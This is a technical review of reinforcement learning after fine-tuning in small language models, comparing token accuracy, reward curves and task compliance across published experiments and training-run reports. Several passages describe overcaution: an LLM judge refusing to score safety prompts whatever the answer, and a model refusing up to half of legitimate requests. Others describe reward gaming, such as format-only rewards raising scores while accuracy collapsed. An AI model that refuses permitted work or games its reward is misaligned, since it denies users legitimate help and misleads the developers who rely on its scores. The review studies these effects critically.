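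*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the sharpening view with 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved under greedy decoding only after RL. Before RL, the model solved all of them within 64 sampled attempts. But its success rate on them was already 23.5% per attempt, so the result is little evidence about harder problems. Sharpening may also reduce variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a run on the larger Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence of reduced variety, because it would fit a change from 20 problems solved to 19 in a test of 30.

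"Sharpening" can also mean, more narrowly, making a model's most likely answers even more likely without checking whether they are right. That would harm the email model. Raising its 52% for the brace and 45% for the comma to the fourth power, then rescaling, would increase the brace's probability to 64%.

This kind of sharpening doesn't explain the gains from RL. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used RL to train three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, either to sharpen their existing output distributions or to maximise a reward for correct answers. Sharpening alone produced limited gains on maths, while the task reward produced much larger ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a method that samples whole answers from a sharpened version of Qwen3-4B-Base. The method helped slightly on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on 120 AIME competition problems,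 where GRPO had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In a further test, the base model wrote the answers, but the GRPO model's top choice of token replaced its own wherever the two differed. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from RL, although the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could evidently write most of each answer but chose poorly at a few points. This doesn't settle whether the GRPO model's better choices reflect a new ability, since the base model might have made them in some of its other attempts.

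Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having an ability. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to multiply five-digit numbers, with worked steps in a minority of the examples. In some runs, the models' sampled answers were already correct before RL about as often as worked steps appeared in the training data. Greedy accuracy was close to zero before RL and close to 100% after it, so RL appears to have taught a new skill if only greedy answers are counted.

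Pass@k at large $k$ is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, as *Primitives and Paths* warns. If a blind guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including at least one correct answer, so a base model can appear to catch up partly by luck.

The strongest argument that RL can go further is that it may build up skills in stages. If a problem needs three steps and the model gets each right 5% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so GRPO will almost never sample a correct solution. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model solves the full problem about half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the base model's limits in this way, while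 ordinary RL often can't.

SFT can teach a model solutions that RL can't find. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that training on a stronger model's answers raises pass@k because those answers contain solutions the smaller model would not have found. SFT may also leave RL less to add. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL after SFT mostly sharpened the model, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving RL to refine them. They tested only up to 32 attempts, though, and a base model might still catch up with more.

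## Experiments with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

RL with a compliance reward should raise compliance if the model's own answers comply some of the time. In experiments on small models it often has, but it has sometimes left compliance unchanged, and in some runs the reward rose while the model got worse at the task.

Some experiments applied RL to models that had already undergone SFT on the task. Others started from a general instruction-tuned model or a pretrained base model, so their results don't show what RL adds after SFT on the same task.

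### Compliance rises

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, ran SFT and RL in sequence on the same data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 prompts with reference answers, taken from a collection called TULU, and repeated the experiment with another called INFINITY. In the RL stage, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward for each was its similarity in meaning to the reference. To measure this, an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

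$$r(z, y) = \frac{E(z)\cdot E(y)}{\|E(z)\|\,\|E(y)\|}$$

$E(z)$ is the list for the model's answer, and $E(y)$ is the list for the reference. The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

This reward penalizes rewording less than token matching does. "We have approved your refund" should score nearly as high as "Your refund has been approved", although the first tokens differ. The reward is also less strict than a compliance check, because an email answer with one wrong digit in the order number would probably score almost as high as a correct one.

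The test was IFEval, and the ranges below cover the two embedding models that the researchers tried.

| IFEval score | Llama-3.1-8B, TULU | Llama-3.1-8B, INFINITY | Qwen2.5-7B, TULU | Qwen2.5-7B, INFINITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 18.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| SFT | 58.4% | 46.2% | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| RL without SFT | 13.7–20.6% | 17.4–17.9% | 53.6–55.6% | 55.5–57.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 62.7–65.8% | 46.5–47.2% | 66.7–67.5% | 54.7–56.4% |

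Adding RL after SFT raised the score by four to eleven points in three of the four columns and by about one point at most in the other. The reward did not measure whether outputs followed the instructions, so the gain came indirectly, as outputs moved closer in meaning to answers that presumably did.

Nearly all of Llama's improvement came from SFT. RL alone barely changed its score, but it did make the model's answers more than 90% shorter on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. The untrained model's answers had been excessively long. With RL alone, Llama had apparently learned when to stop but not how to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B was better at following instructions to begin with, and on INFINITY it did slightly better with RL alone than with both stages.

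These percentages are probably instruction-level scores, which are higher than prompt-level scores, rather than compliance rates in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues report 58.39% for Llama after SFT on TULU, and no whole number of IFEval's 541 prompts gives that figure. The paper is unclear about the starting weights, since it lists base models but mentions adopting the instruction-tuned versions for prompt formatting. An initial score of 18% suggests base weights.

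SFT on TULU cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.0% to 23.1%, and RL raised it only to between 24% and 25%. A developer who looked only at IFEval would miss this loss.

*AgentLTL* reports larger gains, but its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had general instruction tuning and no SFT on the task. The task is to call software tools in a prescribed order. One procedure, for example, has the model fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, then combine the results. The tools perform simple arithmetic under uninformative names, so the model has to follow the procedure to get the answer. Each run receives a compliance score:

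$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

Half of the GRPO reward came from this score, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from how closely the sequence of tool calls matched a model solution.

During training, the average compliance score rose from 0.511 to 0.770 and the average correctness reward rose from 0.296 to 0.728. The correctness reward slightly overstates accuracy because a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. The true share of correct answers must have been between 22% and 30% at the start and between 70% and 73% at the end.

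The gains carried over to new tasks. On a harder benchmark of 360 tasks, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. Tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 per task because the model stopped cycling through the tools without making progress. On 39 tasks that used procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. One pattern, which combined nested loops with branching, stayed at zero.

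The compliance score gives partial credit, so a score of 0.775 doesn't mean that 77.5% of runs complied. Before training, the model averaged 0.562 on the benchmark while getting only about one answer in seven right. The experiment also can't show whether following the procedure caused the better answers, because training rewarded both.

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) asked whether SFT could match RL using the same prompts and checker. The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base rather than a fine-tuned model, so it is included here as a comparison. Each problem involves applying a few filters and transformations to a range of integers, then computing a single number such as a count or a median. The GRPO reward was 1 for the right number and 0 otherwise.

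The SFT runs used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the base model generated 192 answers to each prompt, a program kept the correct ones, and the model trained on those. This removes one common disadvantage of SFT, which is that the model learns from another writer's wording. The ranges below cover three sets of training prompts, except in the last two rows, which are single runs.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
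|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% |
| GRPO, reward for a correct answer | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% |
| GRPO, reward for stating an answer, right or wrong | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | not given |

SFT hardly changed greedy accuracy, while GRPO improved it by 7 to 11.5 points. The SFT data may explain part of the difference. A model answers easy prompts correctly more often, so they dominate the answers kept for training. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of 7,961 training answers came from hard prompts. On the 100 hardest test problems, SFT scored 23% to 30%, compared with 29% for the base model and 41% to 58% for GRPO.

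The age of the samples also mattered. Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection sampling, collecting new answers from the latest model before each of the later rounds. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated SFT from GRPO on one prompt set. Chaudhry added this arm to the comparison after the test results were known, so it is weaker evidence than the parts registered in advance.

GRPO did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On a set of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. This fits the view that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, but the base model's score left almost no room to detect a new ability.

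Better arithmetic also does not account for all of the gain in sampled accuracy. The reward for merely stating an answer raised sampled accuracy by almost 18 points, more than half the gain from the correctness reward, but slightly lowered greedy accuracy. The scoring program looks for a number on an answer line first, then elsewhere if it finds none. A model that always writes the answer line may therefore get credit for more of the answers it could already work out.

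### Compliance stays the same

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, applied GRPO to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that had already been trained with SFT to operate simple web pages by clicking, typing and selecting. The reward was 1 if the model completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

The researchers tested the model with greedy decoding on five versions of each of 11 tasks from the MiniWoB collection. The SFT checkpoint completed 27 of the 55 episodes, or 49.1%. They then did 18 GRPO runs with different learning rates, drift penalties and other settings. The best result was 29 completed episodes, or 52.7%, and an improvement of two episodes is well within the range of chance.

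A test with 55 episodes can easily miss a modest improvement, so Gan and colleagues repeated it with 25 versions of each task. Four of the five strongest set-ups then scored within five points of the SFT checkpoint. One run looked clearly better (p = 0.001, McNemar's test), but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis grouped episodes by task, and six training runs with different seeds averaged 49.7%. Without these checks, the researchers might have reported a false gain.

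The paper describes the 11 tasks as largely mastered, but the average success rate was only 49.1%. That average combines tasks the model nearly always completed with others it often failed. On tasks that the SFT checkpoint completed 20% to 80% of the time, the best reinforcement learning run raised the number of successes only from 13 to 15 out of 35.

To check that their training code worked, the researchers kept the same reward and method but changed the tasks. They tried the SFT checkpoint on all 119 MiniWoB tasks with both greedy decoding and sampling, and selected ten on which sampling did better. On one of these, drawing a line, the model never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded more than half the time with sampling. On the ten tasks, the best GRPO run raised greedy success from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points (95% interval: 8 to 40). Five of six runs improved by at least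 12 points.

Gan and colleagues turn this difference into a test that a developer can run before spending money on RL:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{sampled success rate} - \text{greedy success rate}$$

If headroom is positive, the model already produces good answers that greedy decoding misses, and GRPO can make them the default. If it is zero or negative, the paper recommends using the budget for better SFT data. On the original 11 tasks, sampled success was between 32% and 38%, so headroom was negative. On the first example email, headroom would be 45 points if the model finished correctly whenever it sampled the comma.

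The test needs no training, but a negative result isn't a safe reason to skip RL. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model had a greedy accuracy of 67.3% and a sampled accuracy of 42.5%. Its headroom was about minus 25 points, yet GRPO improved greedy accuracy by up to 11.5 points. That model had not been through SFT and the task was quite different, but the result contradicts the claim that GRPO can only help when sampling already does better on average.

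Averaging success rates across prompts hides some of the prompts GRPO can learn from. Suppose that on one prompt greedy decoding always succeeds and sampling succeeds 50% of the time, while on another greedy decoding always fails and sampling succeeds 30% of the time. Greedy decoding averages 50% and sampling averages 40%, so headroom is minus 10 points, but GRPO could still learn to solve the second prompt. A better test would count the prompts on which greedy decoding fails but sampling sometimes succeeds.

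The positive result also has a weakness, because some of the 22-point gain could come from how the tasks were selected. They were chosen because greedy decoding does badly on them, so almost any change to the model might turn many failures into successes. A run on the same ten tasks with a random reward, like the one in Chaudhry's study, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

On the original tasks, higher learning rates greatly reduced success. At $3\times10^{-6}$, GRPO barely changed the model's behaviour. At $1\times10^{-5}$, average success fell to 33.3%, and at $2\times10^{-5}$ it fell to zero. The damaged models failed because they wrote invalid output. RL had destroyed the format they learned during SFT, even though the reward depended on it. A drift penalty with a weight of 0.05 prevented the collapse at the highest rate, but the resulting model succeeded and failed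 on exactly the same episodes as the SFT checkpoint.

Token accuracy might have given a warning here. Gan and colleagues checked how often the model's top-ranked token at 1,999 fixed points in the text was the same as before RL. At the highest learning rate, agreement fell to zero. If the same happened on reference answers, the model after RL would get every token wrong that the SFT checkpoint had predicted correctly. A moderate fall in token accuracy after RL may only reflect new wording, but a collapse to near zero almost certainly means the model is broken.

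Some of the damage was reversible. In a model degraded by the middle learning rate, restoring either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights from before RL raised success on the intermediate tasks from 11% to 37% or 40%. Restoring an equally large random selection of weights raised it only to 19% on average. The collapsed model recovered only when the researchers restored every group of weights.

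### The reward rises and performance falls

If the reward omits part of the task, RL can improve the score while performance on that part gets worse. One GRPO run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems and rewarded it only for putting an answer between the requested tags. After 100 steps, the model used the tags 100% of the time, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The starting model had general instruction tuning but no SFT on this format.

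Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5%, but use of the tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. When 70% of the reward was for the answer and 30% for the format, accuracy rose to 32.5% and tag use to 83.8%. These were single runs with 50 test problems, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large to dismiss easily as noise.

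Rewarding format alone doesn't always do this much harm. In Chaudhry's 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced greedy accuracy by less than four points. The smaller model may have lost more because its maths skills were less robust, or because it stopped writing out its reasoning, but the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

A rising reward does not always mean a more accurate model, even when the reward checks the answer. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four models that read both images and text. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one-tenth for the format. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and no SFT on the task, the reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on two separate maths benchmarks rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

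They call this "deceptive rewards" and describe it as both overfitting and reward hacking. Overfitting seems the better explanation. The checker wasn't necessarily making mistakes, since a model can get more of its training problems right while getting worse at others. A better checker would not fix overfitting, but measuring the reward on unseen problems might reveal it, and the developer could then stop training earlier.

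The decline was milder when SFT came first. Models that went through both stages ended with lower training rewards than models trained with GRPO alone, but their test scores were similar or better. Choosing between the two procedures by final reward would therefore usually have favoured the wrong one. These are the average scores on four maths tests that include images:

| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
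|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 48.9% |
| SFT | 33.0% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| GRPO without SFT | 31.4% | 45.7% | 47.8% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 34.7% | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.2% |

GRPO after SFT added 1.6 to 2.5 points, but most of the total improvement in all four models came from SFT. Yu and colleagues think weaker models benefit more from starting with SFT because most of their own answers are wrong, which leaves GRPO with few good ones to reinforce. The SFT examples in this study came from larger models in the same family, so a developer with less suitable examples might see a smaller benefit.

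Comparing rewards between models can be misleading too. The three models that Ghosh and colleagues trained on GSM8K had already been through chat tuning, instruction tuning or training on a larger model's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter chat model earned the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was the most accurate. This can happen when a reward has several parts and one model earns more of the points that don't depend on the answer.

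The same study shows that gains on a training task may not extend to related ones. After training on GSM8K, the models improved in 58 of 72 comparisons on other maths tests. The researchers also trained them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There the training reward rose substantially while accuracy on held-out questions changed only modestly, and the models improved in just 28 of 72 comparisons on other reasoning tests. (The comparisons overlap, because each model appears with two group sizes and several numbers of attempts.)

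In one of those comparisons, whether the training helped depended on how many attempts the model had. After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ARC with groups of 16 answers, its score on a set of science and maths questions rose from 40.1% to 41.6% with one attempt, but fell from 68.8% to 63.6% with five. The training therefore made the model better for a product that answers once, but worse for one that can check several answers and keep a good one.

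The reward can therefore be misleading, as token accuracy can. Training software logs both automatically, and both tend to rise because training optimises them or something close to them. The reward has the advantage of being based on answers the model generates itself, but it covers only what the developer thought to check, usually on the training prompts.

To distinguish overfitting from a faulty reward, the developer can score the model's answers to unseen prompts with both the reward and a separate check not used in training. If the reward rises only on the training prompts, the model is overfitting. If it also rises on unseen prompts but scores on the separate check don't improve, the reward is probably measuring the wrong thing.

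Long answers should be counted separately. Chaudhry's GRPO models wrote longer reasoning than the base model. On harder problems, one set of these models reached the length limit 47.5% of the time, up from 13.0% before training, but still got slightly more of the problems right. In a product with a tighter limit, the longer reasoning could reduce compliance.

### A test of token accuracy through both stages

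None of these experiments reports token accuracy before and after RL. The model-editing studies measured both token accuracy and free generation but had no RL stage. So the prediction that total token accuracy can fall while compliance rises has not yet been tested directly on a small model trained with SFT and then RL.

Such a test could use one base model with 1 to 4 billion parameters and a task like the email example, where a program can check every requirement. All the reference answers should pass that check. The researchers would save about five checkpoints during SFT, from well before the lowest held-out loss to well after it, and run the same RL procedure from each. They would need at least three random seeds per checkpoint, because RL results can vary a lot between runs.

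At every saved checkpoint in both stages, they would measure:

- token accuracy on the same held-out references, overall and separately for decisive tokens, template and free wording
- compliance under greedy decoding and under sampling, with a checker that is separate from the reward
- held-out loss and pass@k, as rival predictors of the result after RL
- the share of answers that reach the length limit

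Separating the token types would make a fall in token accuracy interpretable. If RL only changes the wording of the polite note, accuracy should fall on those tokens and hold steady or rise on the decisive ones. If accuracy on decisive tokens falls while compliance rises, the model may be giving compliant answers that differ from the reference, for example by putting the fields in a different order.

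The study would also need controls. Continuing SFT for the same amount of computation would show whether the model just needed more training. SFT on the model's own passing answers, as in Chaudhry's experiment, would show how much of the gain comes from learning on its own text. A run that rewards only format would show how much comes from better-formatted answers.

About 500 test prompts should be enough to compare two checkpoints. If the checkpoints disagree on 15% of prompts and their true compliance rates differ by five points, McNemar's test needs roughly 470 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ranking the five starting checkpoints is harder, because a random ordering would be correct once in 120 tries and would have a fairly high rank correlation much more often. Repeating the study on a second task would help more than adding prompts to the first.

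The RL runs would take most of the compute time, and measuring token accuracy would add very little. Five checkpoints with three seeds each make 15 runs. The single run in *AgentLTL* took about 317 hours on one small NVIDIA machine, so 15 runs of that length would take around 4,750 hours.

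## Reports from individual training runs

Until someone runs such a test, the most direct evidence comes from people who noticed the problem in their own training runs. Most of these reports describe a single run with no control, so more than one explanation usually fits.

### High token accuracy with no test of the answers

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) covers both token accuracy and task compliance, but in separate runs. In the first, SFT on a few hundred worked solutions lowered the loss from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps and raised token accuracy on the example solutions from 75.4% to 93.3%. Verma warns that a model can write garbage on its own even when its loss is falling, but gives no score for the answers this model generated, so the run does not show a gap between token accuracy and the quality of those answers.

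The model already predicted three in four tokens correctly at the start of training. At 93.3% accuracy, it still mispredicts about 13 tokens in a 200-token solution, and any one of them could make the solution wrong. Some of the improvement may also come from memorisation. If there were 400 solutions and each step used eight, the run went through the whole set about six times.

The second run trained a vision-language model to count objects in computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset. Verma warns that teacher-forced accuracy can look excellent while generated accuracy is poor. RL with a reward for the exact count raised generated accuracy from about 78% to 100% in about 127 steps, which took an hour. Verma's summary of the run does not include a teacher-forced figure to compare with the 78%.

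Counting is an odd task for showing this gap. If the answer is a single-token number, teacher forcing has no earlier answer tokens to supply, and the model's top-ranked token is the same in both tests. A gap requires a longer answer or a different decoding method. If the answer also includes five formatting tokens that the model always gets right, and the model gets the number right 78% of the time, token accuracy is (5 + 0.78)/6, or 96%. Averaging over easy tokens would then account for the gap, without Verma's explanation that the model can continue a correct answer but can't produce one.

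A model that is right 78% of the time is also an easy starting point for RL. The chapter doesn't state how many images the 100% figure is based on or whether they were new to the model. RL may well have solved the task, but the chapter describes no run with extra SFT, which might have solved it too.

### Faults that look like a failure to learn

In some of Verma's other cases, a bug led to bad output even though the training log looked plausible. In one, the training software and an image-and-text model handled image tokens differently, so the software scored the wrong positions. The loss looked reasonable, but the generated text was broken. Someone who saw only the loss and the text might have concluded that the model could predict tokens but not write.

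Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the markers that TRL uses to find the model's own turns. When a developer tells TRL to train only on those turns, TRL may stop with an error, or it may mask every token, so the model learns nothing. Verma says the loss can still appear to fall in the second case, which is hard to explain because an average over zero tokens is undefined.

Leaving the mask off is easier to miss. When a model uses tools, most of each training example may be tool output and web pages that the model never has to write. Suppose such text makes up 90% of the tokens. If the model correctly predicts 95% of it but only 60% of the tokens it does have to write, total token accuracy is 91.5%.

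A faulty test can also make a model look broken, as happened in Verma's first evaluation of one model on school maths. The test allowed 512 tokens per answer, the model used them all on reasoning, and the scoring program picked up an intermediate number. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the reasoning mode off and a stricter rule for finding the answer, the model scored 90.5% on 200 problems, compared with 89.5% before fine-tuning. The one-point difference is a third of its standard error, so the corrected test showed neither damage nor improvement.

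In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested how prompt format affects a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. On four questions, they compared the format used in training with chat templates from other model families. With the unfamiliar templates, the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and its answers went off topic. Asked about photosynthesis in one of these templates, it described a photograph of a plant. Higher confidence didn't mean correct answers, since in another test five differently worded prompts in the trained format all produced false statements.

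### A perfect training score and no refusals

The clearest mismatch in these reports comes from the attempts to make Manacá refuse harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues first tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the usual measure of progress is the margin

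$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

One attempt trained the first-generation Manacá on pairs that set a refusal against the model's own harmful answer. Training accuracy reached about 1.0, with an average margin of 1.03. In free generation, the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests (95% Wilson interval 0% to 19%). It didn't produce the trained behaviour on four of its training prompts either.

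DPO accuracy, like token accuracy, is measured on fixed answers with the correct earlier tokens supplied, and a high score is even easier to reach. A positive margin means that the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer since training began, but the harmful answer may still be the more likely of the two.

The preferred answers had an average score of +0.85, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Under the usual definition of this score, the refusals had become $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,900, times more likely. If that increase were spread evenly over a 50-token refusal, each token would be 19% more likely. A first token with a probability of 1% would rise to only 1.2%, and greedy decoding would still begin a harmful answer.

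Menezes and colleagues also point to the first token. They think DPO can fail in this way when the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because a later attempt with about 28,400 pairs from an outside collection also failed. The training may also have been too weak. Doubling the learning rate and increasing the number of steps from 24 to 153 had raised the margin from 0.006 to 1.03, but the paper reports no stronger run on the outside pairs.

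The second-generation model began with SFT on 291,223 general examples. Validation loss fell at every check, from 1.35 to 1.20, but the finished model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,539 written refusals mixed with helpful answers and general examples. The final version refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests (95% interval: 94.1% to 98.7%).

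Manacá therefore gives reason to distrust a teacher-forced score, but not supervised training. It isn't a clean comparison of DPO with SFT, because the detailed DPO results come from the older model and the two methods used different examples.

### How the training mixture changed refusals

Selecting a model only for its high refusal rate would have led to a bad choice. In an early version of the safety training, general examples made up 10.6% of the mixture. That model refused all 16 harmful test requests, but it also refused half of the 34 legitimate ones. Raising the general share to 48.7% cut false refusals to 23.5%, and adding more examples of helpful answers cut them to 11.8%.

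The researchers then trained six models with general shares from 10% to 60%. False refusals fell from 11 of the 34 requests at 10% to two at 50%, then rose to four at 60%. They recommend a share of about 40%, but the best mixtures differ by only one or two requests. The fall from 11 to two is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen, but each mixture was trained only once.

The cause of that fall is less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers kept the number of refusals and helpful answers fixed at 1,819 and added general examples. Raising the share of general examples from 10% to 60% increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. With the same number of passes, the 60% model received more than twice as much training as the 10% model.

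The project's LLM judge, Claude, scored answers from 1 to 10 on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. It refused to score answers to two of the six safety prompts, whatever the tested model had written. Its refusals came back as normal responses rather than errors, so the averages omitted those prompts without warning, in this evaluation and in eight earlier result files.

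The final model averaged 9.00 on the four prompts that Claude scored. Depending on the two missing scores, its average over all six could be from 6.3 to 9.3. The prompts a judge refuses are likely to be the most sensitive, so the missing scores aren't a random sample. The 97.2% refusal rate doesn't have this problem, because a program counted refusals by their wording. However, of the six answers the program didn't recognise as refusals, a manual check found that four were refusals worded differently and one was a real failure, which leaves one unexplained.

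### Did the assistant need reinforcement learning?

In *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules*, Leung (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about SFT. Leung built an assistant for a private system of equipment tags, such as SPS for "supply air static pressure setpoint". The model, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, more than the small models considered here. After SFT on about 5,000 synthetic examples, it answered SPS when the question contained the word "tag", but without that word it invented the name SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint.

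The model may have learned a narrower rule than the developer intended, as with the boxed maths answers. Leung does not report token accuracy, so the case shows only that some failures remained after SFT.

The next training stage was GRPO, with a reward function of about 250 lines of code. For example, if the equipment was outside the system, the model earned +1 for saying it didn't know the tag and −1 for naming a real tag.

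| Leung's test of Phi-4 | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with typos | 40% | 60% |
| Refusing to name unknown tags | 60% | 86.7% |
| All questions | 67.8% | 83.3% |

GRPO without SFT scored 58.9% overall, and DPO after SFT scored 82.2%, so the improvement wasn't specific to RL. DPO apparently worked here, although it had failed to change Manacá.

Leung argues that more SFT data would not have fixed these failures, because cross-entropy doesn't penalize a fluent answer from the wrong vocabulary. But cross-entropy does penalize such answers indirectly, because probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of SPS lowers the probability of everything else the model might write there. Manacá also learned to refuse through SFT alone. None of the seven models in Leung's comparison had extra SFT, so the claim remains untested.

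The percentages fit a test of 90 questions, with 15 in each of the two categories above. If the test was that size, the model correctly answered three more questions with typos and four more about unknown tags after GRPO. Neither gain would be significant under McNemar's test, even if no correct answer became wrong. The overall gain would be 14 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of it could still come from the model exploiting the reward, and Leung lists checking for that as future work.

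### When the measures rank the runs differently

A Hugging Face forum thread, *Inverse correlation during in-training evaluation*, comes closest to the reversal that theory predicts. A user trained four LoRA adapters with TRL, adding general examples (replay) to a new dataset so that the model would keep its old skills. The replay examples equalled 0%, 5%, 18% or 50% of the original dataset. The user noticed that the 5% run had clearly lower token accuracy but followed instructions better on IFEval during training. The post's text doesn't give the model's size or the token accuracies.

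The runs trained on different mixtures, so their token accuracies may not be comparable. If a model correctly predicted 90% of tokens in the original data and 70% in the replay examples, and the examples were equally long, its token accuracy would be 89% on the 5% mixture and 83% on the 50% mixture, with no difference in ability. The difference in mixtures can't fully explain the result, because it would lower the score most in the 50% run, and the user singled out the 5% run.

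The final IFEval scores ranked the runs differently from the tests during training:

| Replay added | Final IFEval score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.66 |
| 18% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.675 |

On IFEval's 541 prompts, the 50% run beat the 5% and 18% runs by about eight prompts and the run without replay by about 35. A lead of eight could easily be chance. For example, if two equally good models disagreed on 40 prompts, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would occur 27% of the time.

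The two sets of IFEval scores may also differ because of how the software loaded the adapter or generated the answers.

A reply in the thread suggests that the replay examples taught the model to obey explicit constraints, which IFEval tests. The explanation is plausible, but it is an opinion about someone else's runs. If it is right, the replay data improved instruction-following directly, and the lower token accuracy was a side effect.

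A student project is a partial counterexample, in which a teacher-forced measure correctly indicated a problem. The project fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. A larger reward model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B only 43.8% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Perplexity on held-out answers worsened from 19.8 to 21.3, although overlap with the reference answers, measured by BLEU, rose slightly from 16.3 to 17.0. When asked about buying a house in Lisbon or London, the model repeated "Confidence: 95%" over and over.

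The baseline scored exactly 50%, which suggests that it was the instruction-tuned model compared with itself, although the project describes it as the base model. If so, the result shows that SFT did worse than the developers' own instruction tuning, not that it made the base model worse.

A version with a penalty for long answers won 54.9% of comparisons, although its perplexity of 20.7 was still worse than the baseline's. The penalty may not explain this result, because the length of a sampled answer gives no gradient unless the training code estimates one, and stopping the training earlier could also have helped. GRPO had the highest win rate, 61.1%, but the reward model used to judge the test had also supplied GRPO's training reward.

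### How much one run can establish

Manacá's single DPO run is enough to show that a model can reach near-perfect training accuracy and still produce no refusals in 16 attempts. It can't show how often this happens or whether another method would have done better, because answering either question requires knowing how much results vary between runs.

Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs each method needs:

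$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

Verma puts $\sigma$ at about five percentage points, close to the 5.1 points for GRPO in the recipe study. Detecting a five-point difference then takes 16 runs per method, and a two-point difference takes almost 100. A difference as large as Leung's 15.5 points would take only two runs per method if Leung's runs varied by a similar amount, but one run per method can't show how much they varied.

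Even the score of a single saved model can be uncertain. One of Verma's search agents, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions. It scored 55.6% and 44.0% on two later tests of 500 questions each. The small sample could explain the first drop, but two samples of 500 would very rarely differ by almost 12 points by chance. Something about the tests probably changed, but Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

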